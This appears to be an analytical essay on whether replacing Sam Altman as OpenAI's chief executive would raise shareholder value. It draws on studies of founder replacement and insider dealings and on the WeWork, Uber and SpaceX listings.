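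Founders can also lose their jobs because their companies succeed. Noam Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) followed 202 internet companies and found that a founder's chance of being replaced rose sharply once the company finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside funding. The doubts about Altman fit this pattern, since they became public soon after OpenAI's largest funding round.

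Jing Chen and Peter Thompson studied 4,172 Danish companies in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster, so an average across the two groups would be misleading.

### A way around the problem

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) is the best-known attempt to separate the effect of replacing a founder from existing differences between startups that do and don't replace one. It covers 11,929 venture-backed American startups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder.

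Ewens and Marx needed a factor that affected how likely a founder was to be replaced but had nothing to do with how the startup was doing. They used non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival. Where courts enforce these strictly, investors have more trouble hiring an experienced executive to replace a founder. Fourteen states changed their rules, some making enforcement stricter and others looser. In their summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Ewens and Marx (2017) reported that founders were less likely to lose their posts after enforcement became stricter, and more likely after it loosened. They could then use the changes in replacement that followed the changes in law as a substitute for an experiment.

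A table in the *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”* covers 8,879 startups and gives opposite results depending on the method. In the simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder were 6.3 percentage points less likely to reach a listing or an attractive sale. In the corrected comparison, replacement raised the chance by 42 percentage points. Neither figure is adjusted for lasting differences between states.

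The estimated effect of 42 points is very large but imprecise, so its direction is much easier to believe than its size. The standard error is 16 points, which means the data are consistent with an effect of about 11 to 73 points. The estimate for a startup's final value is even less precise, with replacement multiplying it by about five and a range from 1.1 to 26. When Ewens and Marx allowed for differences between venture firms, the estimated gain in the chance of success was 90 points, and the top of the range passed 100, which is impossible for a change in probability.

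There are also reasons to doubt the direction of the effect. A looser non-compete law makes it easier to hire a new chief executive, but it also makes it easier for rivals to poach a startup's engineers, which could change its prospects whoever is in charge. Ewens and Marx found no clear link between the legal changes and the number of listings and acquisitions in a state, which is mildly reassuring. They got their data from a venture firm that Ewens advises and invests in, and their conclusion is favorable to venture investors. This makes an independent replication more valuable, though it isn't evidence of a mistake.

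The method also measures the effect only at companies where the supply of executives determined whether they changed their leader. OpenAI is not one of them, because the shareholders who doubted Altman already had a candidate in its chairman but lacked a board willing to appoint him.

Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether, although almost 40% of replaced founders stayed. If that also holds for large companies, moving Altman to a research or fundraising job would help OpenAI less than having him leave, but it might still be worth doing to keep the staff.

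### Evidence that founders matter

Studying deaths is another way to avoid selection bias, because boards don't choose when they happen. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found large, lasting damage to growth and profitability. At larger startups, sales fell by about 60% on average. They attributed the damage to the loss of the entrepreneur's particular qualities rather than to the disruption of changing leaders.

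This can be true even if Ewens and Marx are right. Death removes good and bad founders alike, usually with no successor ready, while a competent board removes the founders it thinks are holding the company back. The typical founder could therefore be very valuable even if the typical dismissed founder is a liability. Heitor Almeida and his co-authors also found a positive link between having a founder as chief executive and company performance, after accounting for the effect of performance on who keeps the job.

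So it matters who judges the CEO. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) credits the benefit of replacing a CEO to experienced investors with good reputations and connections. At OpenAI, the largest investors reportedly supported Altman, and outsiders can't tell how experienced the doubters were.

### What insider deals do to a company's value

The shareholders' main complaint was about Altman's investments, and separate research examines how the market values companies that do business with their own insiders. In *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions*, Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010) studied companies in the 2001 S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed American companies. Those with related-party transactions had significantly lower valuations than the others and slightly lower later returns. The lower returns suggest that investors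 had not marked these companies down too harshly. If they had, the shares should have done better afterwards as prices corrected.

Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?*, found that family companies led by their founders made more insider deals than other companies. Investors usually pay extra for these founder-led companies, but that premium was smaller when the company disclosed insider deals, especially ones that looked opportunistic.

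Selection is a problem here too, because a badly run company may both sign more insider deals and be worth less for other reasons. *Discussion of "Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?"* raised the question of causality about a later paper by Kohlbeck and Mayhew, which linked deals with directors, officers and major shareholders to a poor "tone at the top". The 2001 data also predate a federal ban on company loans to insiders, so some of the deals investors disliked then would be illegal today.

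In 2006 the SEC began requiring public companies to disclose how they review related-party transactions. According to *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure* (2019), these transactions then became less common at S&P 1500 companies, and the decline was associated with higher company values and a lower cost of raising money. The effects were stronger at companies that had been little monitored. These improvements did not require a new chief executive, which supports the case for keeping Altman and having OpenAI disclose more.

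### WeWork and Uber

| Company | Change of leader | Listing | Earlier valuation | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeWork | September 2019 | Withdrawn, September 2019 | $47 billion, January 2019 | About $8 billion in an October 2019 rescue |
| Uber | June 2017 | May 2019 | Nearly $70 billion, 2017 | About $82 billion at the offer price |
| SpaceX | None | June 2026 | About $1.75 trillion sought | About $1.77 trillion at the offer price |

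WeWork is the case closest to what the doubters fear. It took long leases on buildings and rented out the space for shorter periods. Its prospectus, published on 14 August 2019, disclosed that Adam Neumann, its co-founder and chief executive, had stakes in buildings that WeWork rented. WeWork had also agreed to pay $5.9 million for the trademark "We" to a company he controlled. Neumann also had a credit line of up to $500 million secured on his WeWork shares, with JPMorgan among the lenders. Altman borrows from JPMorgan too, though the known collateral is shares in startups other than OpenAI.

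WeWork reversed the trademark deal and reduced Neumann's voting power, but investors still would not pay anywhere near $47 billion. Neumann stepped down on 24 September, and the company withdrew the offering on 30 September.

The same prospectus showed a net loss of about $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion. The $5.9 million was trivial next to that loss and mattered mostly for what it suggested about Neumann's judgement. WeWork's valuation did not recover after he left. SoftBank rescued the company in October at a valuation 83% below January's, which suggests that he had not been the main thing depressing the price. WeWork reached the stock market in 2021, through a merger with a listed shell company, and filed for bankruptcy two years later under other leaders. OpenAI would also have to show investors heavy losses. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger,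 relative to revenue, than WeWork's loss in 2018.

Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. They acted after months of scandal, including complaints of sexual harassment at the company and a lawsuit accusing it of using stolen self-driving technology. His private investments were not the issue. Uber replaced him with Dara Khosrowshahi, who had run the listed travel company Expedia for twelve years and so had far more experience leading a listed company than Taylor has.

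Khosrowshahi had about twenty months to prepare Uber for its listing on 10 May 2019. The shares fell 7.6% on the first day, leaving the company worth about $70 billion, roughly what investors had valued it at when Kalanick left. A supporter of the change could fairly reply that Uber might have been worth much less under Kalanick, or might not have been able to list. The case is good evidence that a company can still list after its founder is forced out, but it does little to show that shareholders get richer as a result.

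### SpaceX listed with its conflicts in plain view

SpaceX is the most recent case and the most awkward for the doubters. Musk stayed in charge, and The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) described the close ties between the rocket company and his other businesses that the prospectus disclosed. The table draws on SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, and includes the dealings of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.

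| Other party | Insider's connection | Disclosed dealings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valor Equity Partners | Founded and run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director | Equipment leases worth $20.2 billion in total payments |
| Tesla | Musk runs it and owns about 20% | $653 million of purchases in 2025 |
| A security company | Owned by Musk | $4 million in 2025 |
| Musk Industries | Owned by Musk | $2 million of rent in 2025 |
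| The Boring Company | Founded by Musk | About $2 million for rent and tunnels in 2025 |

The largest item concerns Gracias, a director and close friend of Musk, rather than Musk himself. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* that Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, called the Valor leases "the worst" related-party arrangement she had seen. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, noticed that SpaceX promised its terms with Tesla were no less favourable than a stranger would get, but made no such promise about Valor. SpaceX also did not disclose in the prospectus whether Gracias had recused himself from the board's approval. It planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing insider deals only when the listing was complete, whereas OpenAI already had a policy and a committee.

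Investors bought the shares anyway. SpaceX sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *SpaceX IPO* (2026), and got slightly more. Trading began on 12 June, and the offering raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that the shares closed 19% up on the first day.

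The gain didn't last. On 15 July the price dipped below the $135 offer price for the first time, according to Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026). The shares closed at $131.11 the next day and fell more than 5% the day after, when SpaceX called off a Starship launch, according to Redmond's *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*. Neither account connects the fall to Valor or Tesla.

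SpaceX's listing shows that disclosed conflicts of interest need not stop a very large listing. The conflicts may still have mattered to investors, who might have paid more for the company without the Valor leases. Some of the demand for shares also had nothing to do with governance. Nasdaq had changed its rules so that a large new company could join the Nasdaq 100 index after 15 trading days. Roytburg cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that index funds might have to buy up to $60 billion of shares as a result.

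Musk's incentives differ from Altman's too. Musk owned about 40% of SpaceX after the offering, not counting unvested shares and unexercised options. If SpaceX overpaid Tesla by $100 million, he would gain about $20 million through Tesla and lose about $40 million through SpaceX. Altman would gain about $31 million if OpenAI overpaid Helion by the same amount. Musk would gain if SpaceX overpaid his own security company, since he would keep the whole overpayment and bear only about 40% of the cost, but the sums are tiny for SpaceX.

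Buyers of SpaceX shares also knew they couldn't remove Musk, who would hold about 82% of the votes. A buyer of OpenAI shares would have to guess whether the foundation's directors might replace Altman and what the company would be worth if they did.

### How much of this carries over to OpenAI

Very little of the startup research applies to OpenAI. The companies Ewens and Marx studied were on average less than four years old, and few startups from the period they studied became large. In a survey they cite of more than 22,000 venture-funded companies, only 0.39% had an exit worth $500 million or more. OpenAI was valued at about 1,700 times that amount in March 2026.

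The 42-point estimate is also of little use for OpenAI. It concerns whether a startup reached a listing or a good sale, which most startups never do. OpenAI would probably list eventually under either Altman or a competent successor. If its chance of listing is already 90%, a new leader can add at most ten points. OpenAI's shareholders care more about the price. The estimate for a startup's final value is more relevant to them, but its range is far too wide to be useful.

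In most venture-backed startups, investors sit on the board and choose a successor they expect to make them money. Altman's successor would be chosen by the foundation's directors, who could reasonably prefer someone more cautious about releasing powerful models. That person might serve the mission better but make the shares less valuable. Studies of successors chosen by investors can't predict the results of the directors' choice.

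Altman would be cheaper to remove than most founders because he owns no shares. SoftBank offered Neumann a package worth up to $1.7 billion to give up control of WeWork, while Altman has no block of OpenAI votes to sell. But a founder who leaves with a large stake still wants the company to do well, and Altman would leave with almost nothing to gain from OpenAI's success. California, where OpenAI is based, generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, so he could start a rival at once and try to hire his old staff.

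The research on insider deals deserves somewhat more weight because it covers established public companies, and OpenAI wants to become one. It gives investors a reason to expect some discount for Altman's holdings, but it doesn't establish how large the discount would be for a company with OpenAI's structure or prove that replacing him would remove the discount.

Uber's timetable may be the most practical comparison. Khosrowshahi had twenty months before the listing to learn the business, hire executives and prepare the accounts. A chief executive appointed at OpenAI in December 2026 would have about six months if the company kept to its reported plan to list in the first half of 2027.
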